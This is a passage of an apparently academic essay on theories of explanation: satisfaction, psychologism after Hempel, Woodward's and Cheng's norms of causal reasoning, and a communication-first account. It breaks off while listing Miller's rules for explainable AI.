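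A second study compared satisfaction with learning. Each of 396 adults read one explanation from an introductory textbook and took a multiple-choice test on it. More satisfied readers did not reliably score higher. Across the three studies that measured actual learning, Liquin and Lombrozo found only weak evidence of a link between satisfaction and learning, and it came from a free-recall test. Their last experiment showed that *believing* one has learned something helps cause satisfaction. This belief also fully accounted for people's preference for explanations with irrelevant scientific detail, because the detail made them think they had learned more.

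These results support much of what Trout says. Satisfaction depends on what people think they have learned, and other research shows people are bad at judging what they have learned. But four multiple-choice questions about one explanation are a crude test, which could have missed a modest connection between satisfaction and actual learning. The explanations also came from a fact book and textbooks and were presumably accurate, so the studies can't show whether true explanations are more satisfying than false ones, which is what Trout's claim is about.

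The evidence of particular errors does not settle this either. Lombrozo compares such errors with visual illusions, which can help us understand how vision works and why it is usually accurate. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that our feelings about explanations are usually accurate too. Experimenters design their materials to produce errors, so their results don't measure how often satisfying explanations are wrong in everyday life. Weisberg's non-experts could still tell good explanations from bad ones on the whole, and Lombrozo's students paid attention to how common the diseases were. The feeling of satisfaction therefore seems to carry some information, but not enough to rely on without another check.

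Satisfaction may also be useful because it encourages further curiosity. People who were more satisfied with an answer were more curious about related questions, and the connection was weaker for unrelated ones. Satisfaction did not appear to make them less curious about the original question. But someone who starts from a false explanation may ask the wrong questions next.

The psychologist Thalia Vrantsidis, quoted in Neuroscience News, recommends checking an explanation by considering causes it doesn't mention and asking whether several factors are at work. That could help the refused applicant if the lender has told her only about her debt, since her income also affects her score. Writing out the explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, would show her what she doesn't know about the scoring rule. But it wouldn't expose the false story about the missed payment, because she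 could write that out without finding a gap.

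## Must anyone understand it for it to be an explanation?

*Psychologism about explanation* is the view that something is an explanation only if it produces, or could produce, understanding in someone. Hempel rejected it, and most philosophers of science have followed him. He thought it irrelevant whether an explanation makes anyone feel that they understand, and evidence that this feeling is unreliable supports his view. But understanding may be more than a feeling. When researchers asked other people, including working scientists, most of the answers conflicted with Hempel's view.

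### Hempel's case

In *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo summarize a 1948 argument by Hempel and Oppenheim. Understanding is either subjective or objective. If it is subjective, it is a feeling of familiarity or empathy, which has no place in a definition of scientific explanation. If it is objective, it means knowing a deductive-nomological explanation, which derives the event from laws and circumstances, so requiring an explanation to produce understanding adds nothing to the definition.

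Hempel and his allies had good examples for the subjective half of the argument. *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be* (Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, 2012) mentions two. Newton's law of gravitation was unfamiliar when he introduced it, but it explained the orbits of the planets. Historians sometimes explain events by the acts of paranoiacs, with whom most readers can't empathize.

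Hempel also compared explanation with mathematical proof. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is equally valid for a child who can't follow it and a mathematician who finds it boring. The word "psychologism" comes from an older dispute about logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that the rules of logic depend on psychology, which first has to describe how people reason. Opponents such as Gottlob Frege answered that an inference doesn't become valid because people find it natural.

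Later philosophers added cases too complicated for any human to follow. Trout imagined a text about how a species arose, and Craver a computer simulation of the human nervous system. If these are explanations, there can be explanations that nobody understands, and psychologism is false.

The 1948 argument, though, leaves out the possibility that understanding is an ability, such as working out what would have happened in other circumstances. Only some people would have this ability, but we could test for it as objectively as we test whether someone can swim.

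### Explaining as something people do

The philosopher Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining. On his view, what people say is an explanation because they intend it to make their audience understand something, so a teacher can explain ionic bonds to a class that doesn't follow. On Daniel Wilkenfeld's "functional" theory, an explanation is instead something that produces understanding in an audience, whether or not anyone intended it. If nobody in the class understands, the teacher has not explained anything to them.

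A convincing story need not be an explanation under either theory. Psychologism makes understanding necessary, and its supporters can also require truth. The refused loan applicant may find the story about her missed payment perfectly clear, but supporters who require truth would reject it as an explanation because it is false.

### Asking people about gamma-ray bursts

Braverman and colleagues expected people to require only that an account *could* make an event understandable. They compared this with being a solvent. A liquid can be a solvent of salt even if nobody ever puts salt in it, but not if something about the liquid prevents salt from dissolving.

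They recruited 297 online workers, who read stories about scientists investigating the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of radiation from space. In one story, a Dr Nikro calculates how brain cells produce experiences of colour. He comes to understand the process, as would any specialist who studied his work. In other stories the scientist's account later turns out to be false, or is too complex for anyone to follow. Participants rated from −3 to 3 how far they agreed that the account "constitutes an explanation". These are some of the average ratings, divided by how many college science courses the participants had taken:

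| The account was | Fewer than five courses | Five or more courses |
|---|---|---|
| understandable and accurate | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| understandable but later proved false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| a text that only beings with better memories could follow | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| a text too complex for anyone | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| a simulation too complex for anyone | −0.61 | −0.37 |

Participants with little science training clearly rated the incomprehensible accounts lower than the accurate, understandable ones. The results for participants with more training are harder to interpret, because each average comes from only 22 to 32 ratings. These participants rated a text about properties that no mind could grasp significantly lower, but their lower ratings for the complex text and the simulation were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

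The second half of the study's title, that accuracy may not be necessary, depends on this smaller group. Their ratings fell by 0.68 when the account was false and by 1.14 when it was a simulation nobody could follow, but neither drop was statistically significant. If the result for false accounts suggests that they don't require accuracy, the other result suggests just as strongly that they would accept Craver's simulation. The groups were probably too small to support either conclusion.

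*Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (Waskan, Harmon and colleagues, 2014) reports a later, larger project by members of the same team. In the first experiment, a scientist builds a model of how gamma-ray bursts arise in a distant galaxy. Some participants read that he came to understand the bursts through the model. Others read that nobody had understood them yet, but that a competent scientist who examined the model could. A third group read that the model was too complex for anyone ever to understand the bursts through it, although it had virtues such as predictive power. People were significantly more willing to call the model an explanation in the first case than in either of the other two. This went beyond the team's 2012 prediction, since it suggested that the capacity to produce understanding was not enough.

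The next experiment, which Lombrozo describes as a memory test, was less direct. Participants read an adapted popular science article about a complex computer model built by a Dr Brown. Later they had to say whether the article had included a sentence stating that his paper and model "provide an explanation" for why a certain type of star produces gamma-ray bursts. The article contained no such sentence, but the researchers reasoned that people who had taken the model for an explanation would be more likely to misremember reading it.

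When participants read in the article that Dr Brown had come to understand the bursts, over 80 percent misremembered the sentence. About 50 percent did so when they read that understanding was only a matter of time, or that it was impossible. Practising scientists made fewer errors overall but showed the same pattern.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo instead describe the question as whether the sentence was likely to be true given the article, which would make the test less indirect. However, *Can There Be a Good Scientific Explanation That Nobody Understands?*, a student research poster (Tonkin, 2024), quotes a passage from the study that refers to what scientists "remember", which agrees with Lombrozo's description.

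An advantage of a memory test is that participants don't stop to think about how to define "explanation". But it is hard to conclude from the test that understanding is strictly necessary, because about half of the participants misremembered the sentence even when nobody would ever understand the model. Some of them may have been guessing. To find out how many, we would need to know how often readers accept a plausible sentence unrelated to explanation.

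Lombrozo offers two other readings of the result. In the version where Dr Brown understands the bursts, he does so by finding large-scale patterns in his simulations. Readers may have been responding to the existence of these patterns, which is a fact about the model, rather than to his understanding. Also, readers of the "matter of time" version may have doubted that such patterns existed. If the article had made it certain that they existed and would produce understanding, more people might have counted the model as an explanation. The capacity to produce understanding would then be enough for something to be an explanation.

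### The chairman and the vice-president

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used simpler stories, so that participants would be less likely to make different assumptions about the explanations themselves. They also used the *side-effect effect*, which Knobe discovered in 2003. In his example, a company chairman starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and saying that he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will *help* the environment and he cares just as little, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Later studies found a similar difference when people judged what he *knew*. One proposed reason for the effect is that breaking a norm reveals more about someone's mind than following one. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo inferred that if "explanation" shows the effect too, people must consider somebody's state of mind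 when they use the word.

In their first experiment, 209 people rated the chairman's knowledge and understanding higher when the programme broke an industry norm. In the second, the vice-president briefly describes how the programme will produce its side effect, and 292 people rated from 1 to 7 whether he had offered the chairman an explanation. The average rating was 5.80 when the programme broke a norm and 5.46 when it did not. Average ratings of the chairman's understanding were 5.30 and 4.66 respectively. The norm made no significant difference when participants judged whether a faulty recorder had captured the conversation, so they were not simply rating everything higher.

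The side-effect effect does not reliably show that people are thinking about minds, though, because it also occurs with the word "caused", as in the story of the missing pens, and causing something requires no state of mind. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo suggest that people confuse causal responsibility with moral responsibility, but Hitchcock and Knobe found the same effect for a wire, which nobody would blame.

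The third experiment depends less on this effect, because the stories told all 382 participants who understood what. These are the average ratings for whether the vice-president offered an explanation:

| | Chairman understood | Chairman did not |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understood | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Vice-president did not | 3.93 | 3.08 |

Once everyone's understanding was stated, it mattered little whether the programme broke a norm (4.40 against 4.33). So people seem to consider understanding when they call something an explanation. But they gave more weight to the speaker's understanding than to the listener's, which Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo call surprising even for supporters of psychologism. Wilkenfeld's own theory concerns the audience. When only the vice-president understood, participants still tended to agree that he had offered an explanation, so they did not treat the listener's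 understanding as necessary.

One possible reason is that people use the speaker's understanding as evidence about the quality of what he said. The stories mostly summarize his words instead of quoting them, so readers could imagine a clearer description from a speaker who understood the subject. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reply with a statistical analysis of the second experiment. They found that ratings of understanding accounted for the norm's effect on ratings of explanation, but found no significant effect in the other direction.

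This reply is fairly weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reverse effect only just included zero (−0.007 to 0.274). In the same experiment, people gave higher ratings for understanding, but lower ratings for explanation, when the norm was about the environment than when it was about the colour of a product. If judgements of explanation simply followed judgements of understanding, both ratings should have been higher for the environmental norm. The stories about colour described a different mechanism, though, which may account for some of this pattern.

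### Several concepts of explanation

Overton searched *Science* to study how scientists use the word "explain" without making up stories for them. He found that they often qualify it ("could explain", "may not explain") and use it mostly at the beginning or end of an article. In 25 uses of "explain", "explains" or "explained", he also sorted what did the explaining (the explanans) and what needed explaining (the explanandum) into data, entities, kinds, models and theories. The explanans always belonged to the same category as the explanandum or to a more general one. For example, a feature of a model might explain a feature of a kind of thing, but never the reverse. Lombrozo warns that the sample was small and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Overton's categories also don't include an audience, so these results can't show whether scientists would still write "explains"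 if nobody understood the model.

Perhaps the question has no single answer because people use "explain" in several ways. Tonkin describes three that Craver distinguishes:

- A fact explains something, as a flat battery explains why a car won't start.
- A theory or model explains something, as Darwin's theory explains the diversity of animals.
- A person explains something to someone, as a teacher explains ionic bonds to a student.

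Psychologism is most plausible for the teacher and least plausible for the battery, which explains why the engine is silent even before a mechanic arrives. Craver treats these senses of "explanation" as separate concepts, each with its own conditions for success. Eric Hochstein replies that they are dimensions on which we can judge a single explanation, which may do well on one and badly on another.

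Colombo (2017), in *Experimental Philosophy of Explanation Rising*, argues that people have more than one concept of explanation. This would help explain why philosophers have proposed many models, each of which fits some cases well and others badly. Colombo's claim is about minds, so it differs from what Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, calls explanatory pluralism, the view that explanations are too varied for any unified account. Explanations could be that varied even if a person had only one loose concept covering them all.

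If people do have several concepts of explanation, the experiments tested different ones. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo asked about something one person said to another, while Waskan and colleagues asked about a model. Neither team asked whether a fact about the stars explains the bursts, so their results don't bear on the ontic view, on which explanations are facts in the world.

### From the word to the thing

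Even if everyone used "explanation" only for what somebody understands, that would not show that explanation requires understanding. People once called whales fish, but zoologists found it more useful to group animals differently, and ordinary usage did not make them wrong. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of deliberate sharpening of a concept *explication*. Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, discusses whether evidence about ordinary usage can help with explication.

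If usage did settle the matter, it would overturn much more than Hempel's view. *Metaphysical Explanation* reports a study of 867 people's judgements about explanations that philosophers regard as non-causal and running in only one direction. Most philosophers would say that a man is stressed because of the state of his brain, and not the other way round. The participants accepted explanations in both directions in this case and two others. One could reply that they were thinking of causes, since stress can raise cortisol, the hormone that stood for the brain state in the story, but this reply already uses a theory to interpret what people say.

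Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo concede that their data don't support conclusions about how people *ought* to classify explanations, but add that philosophers who ignore usage altogether may end up clarifying a different concept from the one they started with. Waskan and colleagues make the stronger point that their opponents relied on usage first. The argument from Craver's simulation works only if such a simulation is an explanation, and philosophers supported that premise by appealing to what they thought everyone would say. The experiments suggest that many people, including scientists, would not say it. So the argument needs a different premise, even if psychologism is false.

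The best reply for an anti-psychologist is to stop using the word "explanation". Hempel could call a true derivation from laws an "account" and hold that scientists should look for accounts, whether or not anybody can follow them. No survey about the word "explanation" could refute that view, because usage determines what the word means but not what science should aim at.

He would still have to say why accounts are worth having. He valued explanations because they help us anticipate and control events, and a computer can make predictions from an account that no human follows. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists who use artificial intelligence in place of traditional models face a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding the brain. If she is right, they have to decide which they want more, and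 they can't base that decision on a definition of explanation. Understanding may matter more to a scientist designing the next experiment than to a doctor who needs a forecast tonight.

### A record that nobody can follow

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that contains a billion adjustable numbers. For every refusal, the lender keeps a complete and correct record of the computation, which a computer can use to derive the result but no human can follow.

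An anti-psychologist who sets aside whether the model's rules count as laws would say that the record explains the refusal. On this view, the lender has only failed to communicate the explanation, like someone who hands a correct proof to a child. A supporter of psychologism would say that the record is not yet an explanation, though someone might make one from it.

If an engineer found a pattern in the record after ten years of study and understood the refusal, supporters of psychologism would disagree about whether the record had been an explanation all along. Those who require only the capacity to produce understanding would say it had. Those who require that somebody actually understand would say it became one that day, although its contents had not changed. Hempel and Oppenheim objected to a similar consequence, that an account could stop being an explanation because new evidence came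 in. A defender of the stricter requirement could answer that a book becomes a bestseller without any change to its text. On a view like Wilkenfeld's, the record might now explain the refusal to the engineer but not to the applicant.

If the lender has promised her "an explanation", on Hempel's view it could keep the promise by sending her the record, but on Wilkenfeld's it would have to send something she can understand.

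## Can findings about people correct a philosophical theory, or a theory correct people?

A survey can show how people use the word "explanation", but not what they ought to look for when they ask why. Philosophers usually say that no "ought" follows from an "is", and this objection applies to any attempt to draw standards from psychology. For example, many people infer that one event caused another just because it came first, but it doesn't follow that they should.

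If the objection ruled out all such evidence, it would also be a problem for philosophers, who gave up Hempel's model largely because of what people would say about cases like the flagpole.

James Woodward, who developed the interventionist account of explanation, accepts the objection in his book *Causation with a Human Face* (2021). He thinks psychology can still help correct philosophical theories, provided we first ask what causal reasoning is for.

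### Judging reasoning by its purpose

In the Brains Blog's *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, Woodward argues that people have goals when they reason about causes, and that a way of reasoning is correct to the extent that it helps them reach those goals. One of the most important is to find relationships we can use to change things. *Causation, from a human point of view*, Manola and Psillos's (2023) review of Woodward's book, applies this standard to the rule that correlation does not imply causation. The rule is worth following because people who ignore it waste effort on changes that do nothing, like someone who pushes down a barometer's needle to bring on a storm.

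The "ought" here comes from the goal. "If you want to control something, look for its causes" is advice about means, like "If you want to slice bread, use a serrated knife". Evidence can show whether such advice is good. Woodward points out that statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely defend their methods this way.

Psychology supplies candidates for such advice. In the Brains Blog's *Empirical Results concerning Causal Reasoning and Their Philosophical Significance*, Woodward imagines that people reach their goals more often when their reasoning has a certain feature. If we can also work out how the feature contributes to their success, we have some reason to recommend it and to doubt a theory that treats it as irrelevant or mistaken. The fact that people reason this way would not be enough without evidence of success.

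Woodward expects ordinary reasoning to contain something worth recommending because natural selection, or learning from feedback, has probably favoured ways of reasoning that work. He also thinks that the right norms depend on human limits. Manola and Psillos describe his example of Larry, a superintelligence who knows the exact causal structure of the world. Larry can calculate every outcome directly, but humans know only part of that structure, so unlike him they need to look for generalizations that stay true when circumstances change.

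Lombrozo's proposal to judge explanations by their function works in the same way. In her experiments with invented creatures, explaining helped people learn categories when there was a rule to find and hindered them when there was none. If the function of explaining is to help people learn categories, an experimenter can test whether it does so without asking whether anyone found the explanations satisfying.

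### What an intuition is evidence of

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's did not, although Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Many philosophers treat this judgement as a fact that any theory of causation has to fit.

Woodward denies that the judgement gives us insight into the nature of causation, and he doubts that it even tells us about "our concept" of causation. On his view, a philosopher who reports this intuition is saying, "I judge that Suzy's rock was the cause, and I expect others to judge the same." The first claim is trivial, but the second is a prediction about other people, which an experiment can show to be wrong.

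According to Woodward, philosophers' predictions have often, but not always, been fairly accurate. They seem to have been wrong about stress and the brain, for example, since participants accepted explanations in both directions. Even a correct prediction is little evidence of which features of a story produced the judgement, and less evidence of what people do when they have to make a real device work.

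Andersen (2023), in *Review of James Woodward's Causation with a Human Face*, thinks that Woodward separates causation too sharply from our concept of it. She argues that no account of what causation is could conflict very far with our concept and still be an account of causation. This is a fair point, but it only limits how wrong our judgements can be as a whole, and any particular judgement could still be mistaken.

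If Woodward is right, a counterexample to a theory of explanation needs support from a goal that explanations serve. The birth-control case has that support because the man would not become pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills. Anyone who wants to control the outcome therefore has a reason to leave the pills out of the explanation, regardless of what most people say.

The judgement about Suzy is harder to support in this way. To save the bottle, we would have had to stop both throws, but control is not the only goal. Manola and Psillos report Woodward's suggestion that we trace a single event back to its causes partly to find out who or what was responsible for it. For example, whose rock hit the bottle matters if somebody has to pay for it.

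### Two rises of the same size

Woodward's example of psychology improving a norm is the work of the psychologist Patricia Cheng. To measure how strongly a cause c produces an effect e, many psychologists had used the difference that c makes to the probability of e:

ΔP = P(e|c) − P(e|not c)

Consider two invented trials of drugs that may cause headaches, each with 100 people taking the drug and 100 similar people not taking it.

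| | Headaches without the drug | Headaches with the drug | Difference | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second trial | 50 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The difference is the same in both trials. By this measure, someone who judges the second drug to be the stronger cause of headaches is mistaken.

Cheng's measure is *causal power*, which Cheng, Novick and colleagues (2007), in *Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning*, describe as the probability with which a cause, when present, produces its effect. To estimate it, people divide all the causes of headaches into the drug and everything else. Suppose that everything else produces a headache with probability b, that the drug produces one with probability p, and that the two act independently. Someone who takes the drug escapes a headache only if neither produces one, which has a probability of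 (1 − b)(1 − p). Therefore

P(e|c) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p) = b + p(1 − b)

Since b is the probability of a headache without the drug, we can solve for p:

p = [P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [1 − P(e|not c)]

In the second trial, about 50 of the people who took the drug would have had a headache anyway, so they can't show us what the drug does. Of the other 50, 25 got a headache, which gives the drug a power of 0.5, so judging it to be the stronger cause is correct after all.

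The two measures differ most in extreme cases. *From Covariation to Causation* (Cheng, 1997) describes a food allergy test that its author took. Her doctor scratched her back in many places and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every scratch, but scratches without food also gave her hives. The difference was therefore zero for every food, which would suggest that she was allergic to none of them. The sensible conclusion is that the test was useless, and the formula is consistent with this because it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

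Cheng's second example is a headache remedy tested on people who have no headaches. Nobody in either group gets one, so the difference is again zero. For a cause that *prevents* its effect, her theory divides the reduction by P(e|not c), and this too gives 0/0. The test can't show whether the remedy works, because nobody had a headache for it to relieve.

People seem to recognize this. Cheng cites experiments in which the effect was equally common with and without a possible cause. When the effect occurred only some of the time, participants judged that the possible cause was not a cause. When the effect always occurred, they said they were uncertain or, if the experimenters did not offer that option, gave a rating about halfway between "cause" and "not a cause". A measure that is zero in both situations can't account for this difference.

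Causal power is also more useful for applying what we have learned to new cases. Suppose doctors give the second drug to a group in which 90 out of 100 people already have headaches. Adding the old difference of 0.25 would predict that 115 out of 100 people will have headaches. A causal power of 0.5 predicts that the drug will give headaches to half of the remaining 10 people, for a total of 95 (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95). In *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, on the Brains Blog, Cheng writes that knowledge of a causal relation would be useless if the relation changed between when we learned it and when we used it.

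Woodward says psychologists dismissed some of these patterns of judgement as irrational until Cheng's theory showed that they were appropriate. People's answers gave researchers a reason to look for a better norm, but the derivation justifies that norm and would be just as valid if everyone had answered differently.

Luhmann and Ahn (2005), in *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power*, object that the theory depends on strong assumptions. For example, the derivation above assumes that the drug acts independently of the other causes, so it would not hold for a drug that gives headaches only to people who are already short of sleep. Cheng and Novick (2005) reply that the contradictions these critics find are only apparent, and spell out distinctions that earlier work on causal learning had left implicit.

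Whether people follow the norm is a separate question. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) report in *From Covariation to Causation* that most researchers accept causal power as a norm, but that others, including Klaus Lober and David Shanks, doubt that it describes people's judgements. The evidence also depends on how experimenters ask about causal strength, and Woodward mentions in *Invariance*, on the Brains Blog, that they have used several different questions.

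The better measure also depends on the goal. A hospital deciding whether to give one of these drugs to patients like those in its trial needs to know how many extra headaches to expect. The *difference* measures this, and it is 25 per 100 in both trials. Someone who rates the two drugs as equally strong may therefore be answering the hospital's question correctly.

### The unusual cause and the best place to intervene

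People tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needed several causes, and the normal one when any one of them would have been enough. Hitchcock and Knobe defend this sort of selection, arguing that it directs us to suitable places to intervene. Others suspect that blame distorts these judgements.

The professor who applied for computers provides a way to test the defence. Her budget committee approves one application in ten and her IT committee nine in ten. Suppose that she wants to apply again and can win over one committee in advance, while a rival who wants to stop her can turn one committee against her. These are her chances of getting the computers:

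| | Both approvals needed | Either approval enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Budget committee sure to approve | 0.90 | 1 |
| IT committee sure to approve | 0.10 | 1 |
| Budget committee sure to refuse | 0 | 0.90 |
| IT committee sure to refuse | 0 | 0.10 |

If she needs both approvals, people cite the budget committee. That is by far the better committee for her to win over, while her rival can stop her through either. If she needs only one approval, people cite the IT committee. That is the better target for her rival, while it makes no difference to her which committee she wins over. In this example, the committee that people cite is never the worse target and is sometimes much better.

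This is good support for the defence, but it depends on both committees being equally easy to influence. People would cite the refused loan applicant's debt because few other applicants owe as much, but what *she* can change doesn't depend on other applicants. If she has been offered a job that pays 50 and can't pay off any debt this year, her income is the thing to change, however unusual her debt is.

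Prescriptive norms are harder to defend in this way. In the story of the missing pens, professors took pens as often as assistants did, so probabilities can't explain why people cited the professor. One could say that the department could more easily enforce its existing rule against professors than stop assistants from doing something they are allowed to do. That is plausible, but so is the idea that people are blaming the professor. Blame can't be the whole explanation, since people judged a misplaced wire the same way, but it may have some influence.

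Whether such an influence is a distortion depends on the question. If the receptionist wants to know who owes her an apology, the fact that the professor broke a rule is relevant. If she only wants to have a pen next Monday, the rule matters only if enforcing it would get her one. She would be making a mistake if she focused on blame and reprimanded professors when she could have bought more pens.

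### Explaining as helping a listener

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) build this dependence on the listener's question into a formal theory. They try to derive the features of good explanations from what a speaker is doing when she answers a "why" question.

Their theory has three steps:

1. A literal listener hears "E because C" and rules out every possibility in which C was not a cause of E.
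2. A speaker predicts how this listener would react, and chooses the answer that would help him act best, minus the cost of saying and understanding it.
3. A more sophisticated listener also asks why she chose that answer instead of another.

An explanation is good to the extent that this last listener does better with it than without it:

goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

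In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and wonders whether that is another part. If it is, he should apologize for both, and if it isn't, he would rather not bring it up. The right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Bob thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so without an explanation, either apology has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

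Bob asks Alice, who says, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this tells him nothing new, since he already knew he was late. But Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he apologizes only for being late and gets 1. The explanation therefore has a goodness of 1 − 0 = 1. An earlier formal theory by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl required an explanation to tell the listener something he did not know. Harding and colleagues think that speakers *usually* do this because it is usually more helpful, and that no such rule is needed.

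They treat other explanatory virtues in the same way. Suppose a house burned down because it had a thatched roof and the weather was dry. A neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof benefits more from hearing about the thatch, while one who may move to a wetter area benefits more from hearing about the dry weather. Short explanations are better because they take less effort. But if two flatmates have both been drinking Bob's milk and he wants to confront whoever did it, naming both is worth the extra words.

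To account for the effects of normality, they imagine a speaker who doesn't know what the listener will need to do, so she gives him information that would help in a "manipulation game". The listener names one factor in advance. He then faces various ways that things could have been, each as often as it is likely to occur, and scores a point whenever changing that factor would change the outcome. If the professor needs both approvals, naming the budget committee scores 0.9 on average, because changing its decision changes the outcome whenever the IT committee approves. Naming the IT committee scores 0.1. If either approval is enough, the scores are reversed. People's judgements show the same pattern.

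In these simple cases, a factor's score in the game equals the old difference, ΔP, with the probabilities referring to interventions. Causal power, by contrast, gives no reason to cite one committee rather than the other when either approval is enough, because each committee guarantees the computers and so has a power of 1. Each measure suits its own goal. Cheng wants to learn something that will still be true elsewhere, while a player in the manipulation game wants to change outcomes in circumstances like the present ones.

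Harding and colleagues agree with van Fraassen that the best answer depends on the listener, but they don't let context decide what can count as an explanation, because the speaker must cite a real cause. Without this requirement, their formula for goodness would allow useful falsehoods. Telling the loan applicant "You missed a payment" might lead her to pay her bills on time and save her money, even though the missed payment did not cause the refusal.

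Their examples are toy cases, as they acknowledge, and they developed the theory without running new experiments. The theory also covers mainly statistical norms. They accept that some listeners want to assign responsibility, and they think interventionists have paid too little attention to this. This aim could explain the effect of the pen rule, but they don't work out such a case in detail.

### How much detail to leave out

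*Proportionality* is the idea that an explanation should describe the cause at the right level of detail. In a standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because the target is red" is a better explanation than "because it is scarlet", since the second suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. Woodward (2021, *Proportionality*) treats proportionality as a matter of degree and holds that a causal claim can be true without being proportional. He favours the description that gives more information about what the effect depends on, because that information helps with control. People's judgements are sensitive to proportionality, so the evidence here fits his norm.

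In the Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo accept Woodward's benchmark, that a theory of causal reasoning should help people reach their goals, but use it against his norm of proportionality. Suppose one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more lung cancer than the others. A description that includes the brand gives more information about who will get cancer. But someone who wants to avoid cancer will decide not to smoke any brand, so for this purpose she loses nothing by thinking only of smokers and non-smokers. More generally, people often seem to discard real information to keep things simple, and by Woodward's standard they may be right to do so.

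In his reply, Woodward says he meant proportionality as an ideal for cases where extra information has no drawbacks. He finds it plausible that people weigh it against other things, such as how widely a claim applies or how hard it is to remember. But he doubts there is a single correct balance, and asks how anyone could build or test a theory if each person balances them differently. This is a real concession, because if the right level of detail depends on what someone wants and how much she can remember, following a norm that ignores both will sometimes lead her to the wrong level.

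*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that the interventionist account can't justify a preference for more abstract explanations, because it puts too few limits on which variables an explanation may use. People's goals could supply some of the missing limits, but those limits would then differ from person to person.

### A reason for everything

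Manola and Psillos call deriving norms from psychology a "double-edged sword". If Woodward takes his norms from how people reason, he may be unable to use them to show that people reason badly. They think his appeal to goals solves this problem, since we can check whether a way of reasoning achieves its goal. Andersen adds that Woodward says little in the book about mistakes people make regularly, such as assuming that whatever came first was the cause. Studying what misleads people would usefully complement studying what makes them succeed.

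A related worry is that a clever theorist can find a purpose for almost any bias. In Hitchcock and Knobe's story, people called the doctor more of a cause of the patient's recovery than the pharmacist because the doctor broke hospital policy. Nobody wants to prevent recoveries, so citing the rule-breaker seems to serve no purpose. A defender could reply that doctors who follow the policy won't sign, so anyone who wants more such recoveries should start with those doctors. The reply may be correct, but it is suspiciously easy to produce, and we could have thought of a similar one if people had chosen the pharmacist.

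The communication-first theory has the same weakness. If people prefer a short explanation, we can say that words take effort, and if they prefer a long one, we can say that the extra information was worth the effort. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the effort and the listener's goals independently, before looking at which explanation people prefer. Icard and colleagues, Quillien and Lucas, and Harding and colleagues also derive roughly the same pattern of causal selection from different calculations, which counts against relying on any single rationale.

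Cheng's argument is less open to this worry. She derived her formula from a stated assumption about how causes combine. A norm must also be able to count some judgements as mistakes, and her formula does this. For example, it implies that it was wrong to conclude from the scratch test that she had no food allergies.

### When the theory should change

When a theory and people's judgements disagree, we should first ask whether they serve the same goal. If they do, and people's way of judging achieves it better for reasons we can state independently of those judgements, the theory should change. This was the case for psychologists who measured causal strength by ΔP but wanted a measure that would carry over to new groups.

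People are making a mistake if they do worse at that goal than they could have. For example, many students in Lombrozo's study chose one disease as the explanation when two were more likely, although most of them knew how to combine probabilities. Their error is not a reason to revise probability theory.

It is less clear whether people are making a mistake when they lack the time or memory to do better. Larry would never prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one, but he doesn't need to economize on calculation. For a person with no idea how common the diseases are, starting with the single disease may be a sensible rule, even though it sometimes fails. Continuing to follow it once the numbers are available is a mistake.

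Sometimes a theory and people's judgements differ because they serve different goals, and then neither has to change. People are right to distinguish Suzy from Billy if they want to know who should pay for the bottle, and a theory built only around control is incomplete for that purpose but not refuted. A difference in goals doesn't justify the loan applicant's belief in the story about the missed payment, because the story won't help her get the next loan, predict what will happen to her neighbour's application or find out who is responsible for the refusal.

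## What happens when a system is built to explain as people do?

A lender that uses software to refuse loans has to decide what its refusal letters should say, whichever theory of explanation is right. Miller's proposal, published in a journal in 2019, is to start from how people explain things to each other, and some designers still follow it.

Researchers in explainable AI mostly hoped that people who understood a system would come to trust it. Miller thought the intuitions they relied on were a poor guide, because someone who knows a decision-making model thoroughly can't easily tell what would help a layperson. He called this "the inmates running the asylum", adapting another writer's phrase. His evidence was an earlier look at a small sample of papers, which typically didn't cite or build on social science. This evidence concerns what the researchers read, so it only indirectly suggests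 that their explanations were bad.

### Four findings and four rules

Miller drew four main findings from the literature. For a designer, they amount to roughly these rules:

1. **Answer the contrast.** People ask why one thing happened rather than another, so the system should work out which alternative the user has in mind.
2. **Select.** People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, so the system should cite one or two causes.
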